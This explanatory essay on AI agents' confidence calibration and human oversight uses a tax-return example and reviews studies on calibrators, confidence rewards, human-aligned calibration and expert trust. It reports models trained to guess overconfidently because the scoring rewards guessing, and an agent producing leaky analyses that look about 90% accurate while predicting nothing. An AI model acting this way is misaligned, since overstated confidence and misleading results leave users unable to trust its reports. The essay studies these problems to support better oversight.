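Models are overconfident partly because of how developers train and test them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) that most tests mark answers only as right or wrong. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none. Training with the same kind of reward teaches models to guess. One remedy is to train a separate program to judge the agent, leaving the agent itself unchanged, and another is to change the reward.

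Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, take the first approach. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and their program, called a calibrator, reads these probabilities over the whole course of a task. It reduces them to 48 numbers, which describe such things as how the probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, what they look like in the first and last steps, and how many steps there are. It then calculates

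confidence = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b),

where the x's are the 48 numbers and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b come from past tasks whose outcomes are known. Zhang and colleagues kept the formula this simple because records of agents' work are costly to collect. With 100 to 400 examples, it was more accurate and more stable than the neural networks they tried.

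They tested it on eight sets of questions and tasks with models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1. For three of the sets, the table compares it with the confidence the agents stated themselves. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence and then averaged across the groups, with larger groups given more weight.

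| Test | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrator | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration became excellent but discrimination hardly improved. The calibrator's confidence scores reflected how often the agent fails on that benchmark, but did little to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. A user would learn to distrust nearly every answer, which is useful, but would not learn which few to keep.

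A calibrator can also fail on tasks unlike those it was trained on. One trained on multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 for one trained on that exam. Training on a wide mixture of tasks works better. A calibrator trained on seven of the eight sets had an ECE of 0.118 on the remaining one, GAIA, which consists of tasks that require planning and tools. One trained on GAIA itself had a worse ECE (0.142) but a better AUC (0.686, compared with 0.647).

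Building such a calibrator for the shop owner would probably require a few hundred tax returns with the errors already found. It would also require the agent's token probabilities, which a vendor may not share. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a related method for coding agents that reads a model's internal activations, which requires even closer access to the model.

### Rewarding confidence for the eventual outcome

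Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, changes the agent itself. The agent states a confidence with every action it takes, and training compares each of these figures with how the whole task turned out. The reward for a stated confidence c is

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honesty pays under this rule. If the true chance of success is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.70 and stating 50% earns 0.75. Judging by the final outcome also avoids having to decide whether each step was correct, which is often impossible because many routes can lead to a good result.

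Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). On recorded tasks, the AUC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. Steps in the top tenth by confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful task.

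Part of this gain reflects the fact that tasks that run long tend to fail, which anyone watching the agent can see. A formula that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and the amount it had written had AUCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, which beat the trained confidence in two of the three settings. After removing the effect of these two clues, Hathidara still found AUCs of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training, so the agent had also learned something else.

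A second experiment trained the agent while it worked on live household tasks, using four variants of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful tasks. The agent also got better at distinguishing steps that led to success from those that did not. Among the first three steps of each task, the 10% with the highest confidence led to success 49% of the time before training and 56% to 66% after it. The agent completed about 20% of the tasks both before and after training.

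Nearly all the improvement came from the agent recognising which tasks it would fail. When it attempted the same household task several times, training did not measurably help it tell the good attempts from the bad ones, though training helped somewhat early on in the text adventures. If the same were true for tax returns, an agent could warn the owner at the start that her return is a kind it often gets wrong, and she could go to an accountant instead. It would be less help in choosing between two drafts of the same return. The training also needs many tasks whose outcomes are quickly known, and mistakes in real tax returns may take years to be discovered.

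### Keeping knowledge up to date

The training described so far adjusts an agent's confidence once, but tax law changes. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, set out a mathematical framework for an agent that keeps testing what it knows. They observe that current agents read public forums and websites but post nothing back, so nobody corrects them. They call this one-way use of public knowledge "epistemic asymmetry", a term that does not refer to the gap in knowledge between an agent and its user.

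In the framework, the agent keeps two counts for each proposition it tracks, α for supporting evidence and β for contrary evidence, just as a user can keep counts of an agent's successes and failures. It might post an answer about a deduction on an accountants' forum and treat the response as a new piece of evidence y, which is 1 if the response supports the answer and 0 if it contradicts it. The counts then change as follows:

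new α = γ × old α + y

new β = γ × old β + (1 − y).

The forgetting factor γ is a number slightly below 1, so old evidence loses a little weight at every step. The total of the two counts, N, is the effective amount of evidence. At each step it becomes γN + 1, and it stops growing when the loss equals the gain:

N = γN + 1, so N = 1 / (1 − γ).

With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the limit is 100 pieces of evidence, because the agent then loses 1%, or one piece, at each step and gains one new piece. If the evidence is evenly split, the same formula as for a user's counts gives a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 101), or about 0.05. The agent therefore stays uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, however much evenly split evidence it collects.

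With a higher factor, the agent can become more certain but is slower to notice a change. The last column below shows how long the agent's estimate takes, on average, to move halfway to a new value.

| Forgetting factor | Limit on effective evidence | Standard deviation at even odds | Steps to move halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.109 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.050 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 693 |

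These figures assume that new evidence about the proposition arrives at every step. If it arrives only every tenth step, while old evidence still fades at every step, a factor of 0.99 limits the effective total to about 10 instead of 100.

The variance of the agent's belief, which is the square of the standard deviation, gives it a reason to seek feedback. If the agent forgets nothing, the variance shrinks towards zero as evidence builds up, and the agent eventually gains nothing by asking. If it does forget, the variance normally stays above some minimum, so the agent always has something to learn. For a given amount of evidence, the variance is greatest when the agent's estimate is 50%, and one new result then reduces it the most. The agent therefore posts about whatever it is least sure of, for its own benefit.

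An agent can't keep counts for every proposition, so the framework includes an eviction rule. When no evidence about a proposition arrives, its effective total is multiplied by γ at each step. Once the total falls below a chosen minimum, the agent deletes the counts and goes back to what the model learned in training. With γ = 0.99 and a minimum of 10, a proposition whose total starts at 100 lasts about 230 steps without new evidence. This frees memory for questions that come up often. But if a rarely used tax rule has changed since the model's training, the agent would eventually discard the correction and return to the old rule.

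### How well does the framework hold up?

Chong and colleagues tested the framework only in simulations. They created 100 propositions and had the evidence support each one 80% of the time for the first 500 steps and 20% of the time after that, as if expert opinion had reversed. With a factor of 0.95, the agent's estimates were noisy but adapted quickly. With 0.999, they were the most accurate before the change but recovered even more slowly than the estimates of an agent that never forgets.

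They attribute this slow recovery to the agent's long memory, since a forgetting factor of 0.999 lets it hold up to 1,000 pieces of evidence, while the other agent had collected 500. But under their update rule, if both agents start from nothing and receive evidence at every step, the forgetting agent has an effective total of only about 394 after 500 steps, so it should adapt faster than the other. Unless the simulation gave the forgetting agent a larger starting count, the explanation does not fit the formula.

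Two further simulations compared an agent that seeks feedback where its variance is highest with one that picks propositions at random. When all propositions were equally easy to reach, the first agent was more accurate until opinion reversed, then did worse than the random one for a while because it had to undo its firm beliefs. In the other simulation, a few propositions came up often and most came up rarely, as in real use. The first agent overtook the random one around step 900, about 400 steps after the reversal. If opinion changed more often than that, the first agent might never catch up. Chong and colleagues suggest letting the agent discard its counts when a result is very surprising, but they did not test this.

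The simulated public is also more helpful than a real one because its responses are designed to follow the true value of each proposition. On a real forum, a popular mistake about home offices could win approval every time. The agent would then become more and more sure of it, because the minimum uncertainty exists only if some of the evidence disagrees. If the agent started from counts of 50 and 50 with a factor of 0.99, 500 approvals in a row would raise its estimate to 99.7% and reduce its standard deviation to about 0.006. It would then have almost no reason to ask again about the proposition it had most wrong. Chong and colleagues state that the minimum depends on mixed evidence, but they do not discuss this consequence.

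The opposite problem arises when experts are divided on a question. Once the effective total reaches its limit, more evidence can't reduce the variance, and an even split keeps it high. The agent would keep asking about the dispute while its knowledge of settled rules faded. Chong and colleagues want agents to distinguish their own ignorance from disagreement that evidence can't resolve, but variance alone does not do this.

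The framework also treats each proposition as independent, which Chong and colleagues list as a limitation. Many tax rules depend on the same definitions. If the agent finds that it has misunderstood what counts as business use, it should become less sure about the van, the phone and the home office together. With separate counts, it would have to learn about each one independently.

No users took part in this work, and the framework models what an agent knows, not what a user should believe about the agent. The agent also can't learn about its owner's weekend errands from a forum, only from her. Still, she could use the forgetting factor in her own record of the agent. If she multiplied her old counts by 0.95 each time she checked an answer, her record would adjust fairly quickly to a new model. But the record would never carry more weight than 20 checked answers, so even after years of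 checking, an estimate of 80% would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

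## Why can accurate confidence still lead a user to the wrong choice?

Even if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, the shop owner has to combine it with her own. She may know something about a deduction that the agent doesn't, so she will normally be more willing to claim it when she feels sure. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this sensible habit can keep a user from making the best decisions. They wanted to explain why people in some earlier experiments made better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones.

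### A calibrated agent and a confident user

Suppose the agent gives every deduction a 60% chance of being allowed. The owner has low confidence in half of the deductions, and the rules allow 80% of these. She has high confidence in the other half, and the rules allow only 40% of them. Perhaps she is sure of deductions her friends told her about, which often aren't allowed, and unsure of obscure ones the agent found in the tax code. The agent is calibrated because the rules allow 60% of the deductions overall.

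As before, a deduction saves her $300 if the rules allow it and costs her $500 if they don't, so it is worth claiming when the chance that it's allowed is above 62.5%. Claiming a deduction with an 80% chance gains her $140 on average, and claiming one with a 40% chance loses her $180. The table shows what she can expect from ten deductions, five of each kind.

| Policy | Expected result |
|---|---|
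| Claim only when her confidence is low | $700 |
| Claim none | $0 |
| Claim all | −$200 |
| Claim only when her confidence is high | −$900 |

An owner who acts more readily when she is more confident makes the wrong choice in each case. If she instead relies only on the agent's 60% confidence, she claims nothing and misses out on $700.

Her confidence is a bad guide in this example, but the same thing can happen when it is a good guide on average. The next table adds numbers to an example from the proof by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez. It shows the chance that the rules allow a deduction for each of six equally common combinations of her confidence and the agent's.

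| Owner's confidence | Agent gives 53% | Agent gives 60% | Agent gives 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | – | – | 40% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | – | 60% |
| High | 80% | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| Average | 53% | 60% | 80% | |

The agent is calibrated, and the deductions the user feels surer of are more often good. Yet when the agent gives a deduction a 60% chance of being good, she should claim it if her own confidence is medium and leave it out if her confidence is high. With one deduction of each kind, the best policy earns $420. She can earn at most $240 if she never becomes less willing to claim as her confidence or the agent's rises. Under that restriction, claiming the good deductions (medium confidence and 60%, high confidence and 53%) means also claiming the bad one (high confidence and 60%).

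Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a user who follows this habit rational. That word is too strong, since an owner who had the table could break the habit and earn the full $420. Without the table, she can't see the pattern from either number. People do seem to have the habit, though. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, students resisted the AI's answers more when they were surer of their own.

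### What alignment means

The agent's confidence is aligned with the user's if the true chance of a good outcome never falls when one or both of them rise and neither falls. (This is a narrower meaning than in "AI alignment", which concerns whether AI systems do what people want.) The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

MAE = max [P(good outcome | a, h) − P(good outcome | a′, h′)], over all pairs with a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′,

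where a and a′ are levels of the agent's confidence and h and h′ are levels of the user's. It is zero under perfect alignment. In both examples it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

With perfect alignment, the best policy that follows the sensible habit is also the best policy overall. Otherwise, it falls short by at most the alignment error times a number that depends on the stakes. For these deductions that number is $300 + 1.5 × $500 = $1,050, so an error of 0.4 could cost the owner up to $420 per deduction. The actual shortfalls are $70 in the first example and $30 in the second, so the limit is loose.

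A designer can improve alignment by calibrating the agent separately for each level of the user's confidence, a method called multicalibration. In the first example, the agent would ask the owner how sure she was, then give 80% when her confidence was low and 40% when it was high, and she could simply follow those figures. But the designer would need enough past cases with known outcomes at every level of her confidence.

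Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in existing data from 471 people who made judgments with AI advice. Advice improved people's judgments on all four tasks, but people with advice did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities in photographs, which was also the best-aligned task. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this only weakly supports the theory.

### The card game

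*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment with 703 people that varied alignment while keeping the AI calibrated. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They stated their confidence that it was red, saw the AI's confidence, and could then revise their answers. For each confidence level the AI gave, there was one pile with more red cards than that level implied and one with fewer by the same amount, so the AI's confidence was right on average.

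The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, people tended to see extra black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure, and extra red cards when it was less red. This made them less confident in red when red was more likely than the AI's figure indicated. A second group saw cards biased the opposite way, and a third saw an unbiased sample. The alignment errors were 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06.

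The best guess was always the colour of most cards in the pile. When people's first guess was wrong by this standard, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the right one. When their first guess was right, they were 1 and 2 percentage points less likely to keep it.

Alignment alone may not explain the larger effect. The cards shown to the least aligned group moved people's confidence closer to the AI's figure, so the AI disagreed with them less often and had fewer chances to correct them.

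A fourth group, which provides a cleaner test, saw the same kind of cards as the least aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's figures by multicalibration, using data from 302 other participants. This reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. People did better by about 0.02 whether their first guess was wrong or right, though the evidence was strong only when it was right. For a designer, who can adjust the agent's figures but can't choose what the user has already seen, 0.02 is probably the more realistic estimate.

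### Learning when to follow the agent

Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how much a user loses while she is still working out when to act. They measured this by regret, the total amount by which her decisions are expected to fall short of the best policy. Suppose she has H levels of confidence, the agent has B levels, and she makes T decisions. Without alignment, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

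√(H × B × T).

With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it to at most the order of

√(H × T × log T).

Under alignment, the number of confidence levels the agent uses no longer matters. If the owner has four levels of confidence and the agent has ten, she would have to learn what to do in 40 combinations without alignment. With it, she needs only four cutoffs, one for each level of her own confidence, and claims a deduction whenever the agent's confidence is above the cutoff for her level. The formulas leave out constants, so they don't give the number of decisions she would need.

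Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. A program that assumed alignment learned with less regret than one that treated each combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was "Census", the worst-aligned task, in which people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Programs did all the learning in these tests, and they were told the right answer after every decision. The shop owner rarely finds out the right answer, so she would learn much more slowly.

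### What should the agent show?

Experiments suggest that people follow confidence displays closely, which helps only when the display separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026), 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles. They answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, the gain was only 2 points.

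Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated, but it separates right answers from wrong ones, so the study is better evidence for the value of discrimination than of calibration. The puzzles may also explain part of the gap, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels.

Most people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, especially on complicated or important topics. This doesn't show that they would decide better with percentages, and one participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels because people interpret percentages differently, and earlier studies had treated 75% as high in one case and medium in another. But the shop owner deciding on her deductions could not tell from "medium" whether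 the chance was above or below 62.5%.

A display can also change how confident users are in themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people became less sure of their own final answers when the display showed uncertainty about the AI's whole answer or about relations between things in it, but not when it marked single tokens.

Such changes can last after people stop using the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. During practice, one group saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. Another saw the same AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

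Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and its expected calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points in all three groups. The novices' initial judgments were too extreme. Nearly half were at 10% or below or at 90% or above, but the novices were right only about 69% of the time. The cautious display seems to have helped by making them more cautious too, so it might harm people who already doubt themselves too much. The experiment tested unaided judgment, so it doesn't support showing the owner understated confidence while she is deciding about a deduction. It does suggest that using an agent can change a user's confidence, so a designer who has fitted the agent's figures to that confidence may have to adjust them again.

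### When should the agent stay silent?

An agent can also withhold its advice. The usual reason is that it is unsure, but Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose that it also consider how the user is likely to respond. When the agent disagrees with the user, it should speak only if

p × (expected loss from her answer − expected loss from its answer) > c,

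where p is the probability that she accepts the advice and c is the cost of the time and effort she spends on the disagreement.

Suppose the owner plans to claim a deduction, the agent is 80% sure that she shouldn't, and either mistake would cost her $500. Her choice has an expected loss of $400 and the agent's has $100, so accepting the advice would save her $300 on average. Considering the advice takes $50 worth of her time. If she has a 50% chance of accepting it, the advice is worth $150 and the agent should speak. If the chance is 10%, the advice is worth $30 and the agent should stay silent. If considering the advice cost her nothing, the agent should speak whenever its answer was better than hers, even if she was unlikely to listen.

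Wolczynski and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users making decisions about heart disease, loans and whether staff might leave. An advisor that was trained only for accuracy and gave advice on every case sometimes left users worse off than no advice at all, even when it was more accurate than they were. The selective advisor largely avoided such losses. But the simulated users accepted advice according to a formula, and an advisor for real users would need a record of how each person decides and responds to advice.

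The rule also ignores the risk that the owner may take the agent's silence as agreement when it is 80% confident that she is wrong. A short list of doubts to read before filing would take little of her time and would not hide the problem.

The rule treats each decision separately, but withholding advice on one question can affect how people respond to advice on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, each between two good options. The AI's advice always favoured one of them. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and showed them "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random. They compared how often each group switched to the AI's choice on the last two decisions,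 when everyone got advice.

Among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial expertise highest, 38.2% switched after constant advice and 53.3% after some silence. Among the rest, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Participants' self-rated expertise predicted how they responded to silence, but their actual accuracy did not.

Withholding some of the advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of it. When their first answer was wrong, those who got constant advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later. Among those who sometimes got no advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. This second group also reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 points of the 15-point difference between the groups.

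The comparison may make silence look slightly better than it is. The other group got advice to choose the alternative good option instead of the two silences, and that advice was of little use to anyone who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that the extra disagreement discouraged the experts. The silences were random, so participants could not use them to tell which decisions were hard. If a tax agent stayed silent only when it was unsure, its silence would be a reason to ask an accountant.

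### From yes-or-no choices to an agent's work

The theory of alignment covers decisions with two options and two outcomes. Deciding whether to claim a deduction fits this well, as does choosing between filing a return and paying an accountant to check it. Much of what agents produce, such as a business plan, doesn't fit this form. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that the theory could be extended to more than two options, but think sequences of decisions would be much harder to handle. In a long task, the user's own confidence also changes as she reads.

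The theory also assumes that the user forms her own confidence before she sees the agent's. An owner who delegates her whole return has no opinion on most of its lines. The agent's confidence can't conflict with hers there, so ordinary calibration is enough, provided it holds for those lines in particular. The risk is greatest on the few lines where she does have a view, such as the van and the refunded deposit. The agent could ask how sure she is about these before it shows its own confidence. To adjust that confidence properly, its vendor would still need outcomes from many other owners who had been equally sure.

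## How can a user judge work they could not have done themselves?

The shop owner can check the lines of her tax return that depend on what she knows, such as how she uses the van. She would need to know tax law to check most of the others, and she delegated the return because she doesn't. The agent's confidence helps only a little if the agent can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. She therefore needs other evidence about the agent, or a way to check its work that takes less knowledge than doing it.

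This is an old problem in philosophy. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree, can't settle the question from his own knowledge, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

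### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises are "esoteric", meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. But the novice may still learn something from watching two experts debate. If one answers every point the other makes and gets no answers in return, that expert probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Language models produce them for almost any position, so fluency is even weaker evidence of an agent's expertise. The shop owner also usually hears only the agent's side.

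Agreement between experts is stronger evidence the more independently they reached their views. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. Learning this multiplies the odds that H is true by

A user who cannot check a claim H directly can still weigh the fact that X and Y both believe it. The strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]. The first factor is how many times more likely X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H.

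The second fraction is 1 if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's opinion then adds no evidence to X's, however reliable Y is. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

Suppose the owner thinks a deduction is as likely to be allowed as not, and an agent that is right 80% of the time tells her it is allowed. The odds that it is allowed become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second agent is equally good and makes its errors independently, its agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second agent is a copy that always gives the same answer, the probability stays at 80%. Two different models probably fall between these cases. If the second agrees with the first in 95% of cases where the first is right and 70% of cases where it is wrong,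 its agreement raises the probability only to about 84%. Shared errors can be common even between models from different companies, as Kaddour and colleagues found when agents predicted whether software tasks would succeed.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that opinions that are not independent can sometimes add evidence. If people choose their guru carefully, for instance, the size of his following is some evidence that he is worth following. But a second copy of a model has not chosen to agree with the first, so this defence doesn't help an owner who asks the same agent twice.

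A benchmark score is the closest thing an agent has to a credential. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because a certifying body passes people who have mastered what its own experts consider fundamental. But an exam designed for people can mislead when a model takes it. A model can match a doctor's score on a licensing exam without having learned to get the relevant facts from a patient, which doctors who pass have usually learned to do.

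Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The owner could ask how the agent's vendor makes money. A vendor that attracts customers by promising large refunds has a reason to build an agent that claims too much. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice, because a second opinion will probably share it too. Models trained on similar text and rewards raise the same difficulty.

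Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use them, even though checking an expert's past answers seems to require expertise, because a claim that only experts can judge at one time can be easy for others to check later. Few people can predict the date of a solar eclipse, but anyone in the right place that day can see whether the prediction was correct. Likewise, a car owner who doesn't understand engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Such successes are especially good evidence when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely.

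An agent can quickly build a track record on work whose results soon show, such as a web page that has to load. A record on tax returns takes longer to build because errors in them surface slowly. According to Goldman, a novice can also infer that people trained by proven experts are probably experts. The same inference may not hold for a vendor's next model, because the kinds of errors can change from one model to the next.

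*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) points out that Goldman and his successors chose to assess the speakers because a novice has little hope of settling the issue itself. A user of an agent is sometimes in a better position, because she has a finished piece of work and may be able to check parts of it even if she could not have produced it.

### A finished analysis with a hidden flaw

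Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company try to judge an agent's work on a data science task. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The company had used the same task in hiring data scientists, who got several days for it. Everyone used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and thought aloud while working.

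Participants were told that the data did not show who had left the company, so they had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to make an error that data scientists call label leakage. It made up a label for "has left" from some columns and then used the same columns to predict it. For example, it might count everyone with few meetings as having left, and then find that having few meetings predicts leaving. The resulting model appears to be about 90% accurate or better but gives no information about real departures.

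Of the 20 notebooks (documents that combine code, results and text), 15 included a trained model and so could have contained this flaw. Eleven of them did. None of the 11 people responsible noticed it, including four who counted as experts based on their self-reported data science experience.

People who delegated more finished more of the task. The 13 who left the implementation to the agent completed 68% of the required parts on average, and the six who steered it step by step completed 27%. But those who stayed more involved understood the result much better (a correlation of 0.73). One designer sent the agent only two prompts and handed in a notebook with every required part, but could not explain how the model worked and had not realised that the data lacked a label.

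The evidence that delegation made the work less valid is weaker. Ma and colleagues say in their abstract that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Notebooks by those who delegated the implementation got lower marks for validity, 52% compared with 62%, but they report no statistically significant link in the results section. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The time limit also matters, because some of the careful workers might have finished with another hour.

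Before the session, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those with higher scores were more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. If this also holds for tax returns, the owner's confidence in her return may mostly reflect how much she trusted the agent before it started.

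Several natural ways of checking failed. Two participants asked the agent to criticise or check its own work, and both handed in complete notebooks without catching the leakage. Two others read the agent's output closely, one of them almost line by line, and both scored only 38% for validity. One said she could not really pick out issues but would keep reading. Another model was also an unreliable checker. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra to propose marks, and human experts corrected 15 of the 160, mostly because it had sometimes missed the leakage.

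A separate exercise without AI suggests which errors people overlook. Participants reviewed a flawed analysis of how employees use a software tool. Most caught mistakes that the text stated openly. For example, 70% objected to the decision to leave out everyone who did not use the tool. But nobody noticed that the analysis treated correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, as real negative relationships. Participants could have found that error by comparing the text with the numbers it described, without advanced statistics. The owner could similarly compare each amount on her return with the receipt or bank statement it is supposed to come from.

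### Do people check the work of agents they trust?

People who trust an AI highly may still say they would check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people, mostly computer science students, seven short videos of everyday activities. For each video, participants saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI and rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then chose whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output themselves, or delegate fully.

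| Trust rating | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (175 trials) | 88 | 84 | 3 |
| 3 (153 trials) | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 (64 trials) | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Participants chose to check in 67% of the 217 trials with a rating of 3 or 4, and to delegate fully in 21%. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a category with more delegation were about 15 times as high, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 7 to 31). Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even after Chiatti and colleagues adjusted for trust, perhaps because they had grown used to the AI or become tired.

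These were statements about the future, and participants could promise to check without having to do it. People in the study by Ma and colleagues were poor judges of their own involvement. Seven of the 12 novices said they usually stayed more involved than they did in the session, and none said less. Among the eight experts, three overstated their involvement and five understated it. Some of the gap may be because the question was about their usual work, while the task in the session was unfamiliar.

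Interviews with software developers suggest that checking can become a formality. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked ten practitioners how they review the plans that coding agents write before changing any code. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or simply approved them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One described answering the agent's repeated confirmation requests with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Some had a sensible reason, because they expected to inspect the resulting code or could easily undo it. An owner who skims her tax return before filing it can fix a mistake only by amending the return later.

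### What happens when experienced people use AI

Users may also misjudge how much an agent helps them. Software developer Simon Willison described a trial by METR in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

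The slowdown result is now out of date. In an update, METR (2026) reports a second trial that began in August 2025. For ten of the original developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks it likely that AI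 sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and agents have improved further since. The first trial still shows that people who know their work well can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time. A shop owner who feels that the agent saved her a weekend may be right, but that feeling is poor evidence of the quality of the return.

Doctors can be misled by wrong advice even after training in how to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got recommendations without errors, while the other half got recommendations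 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

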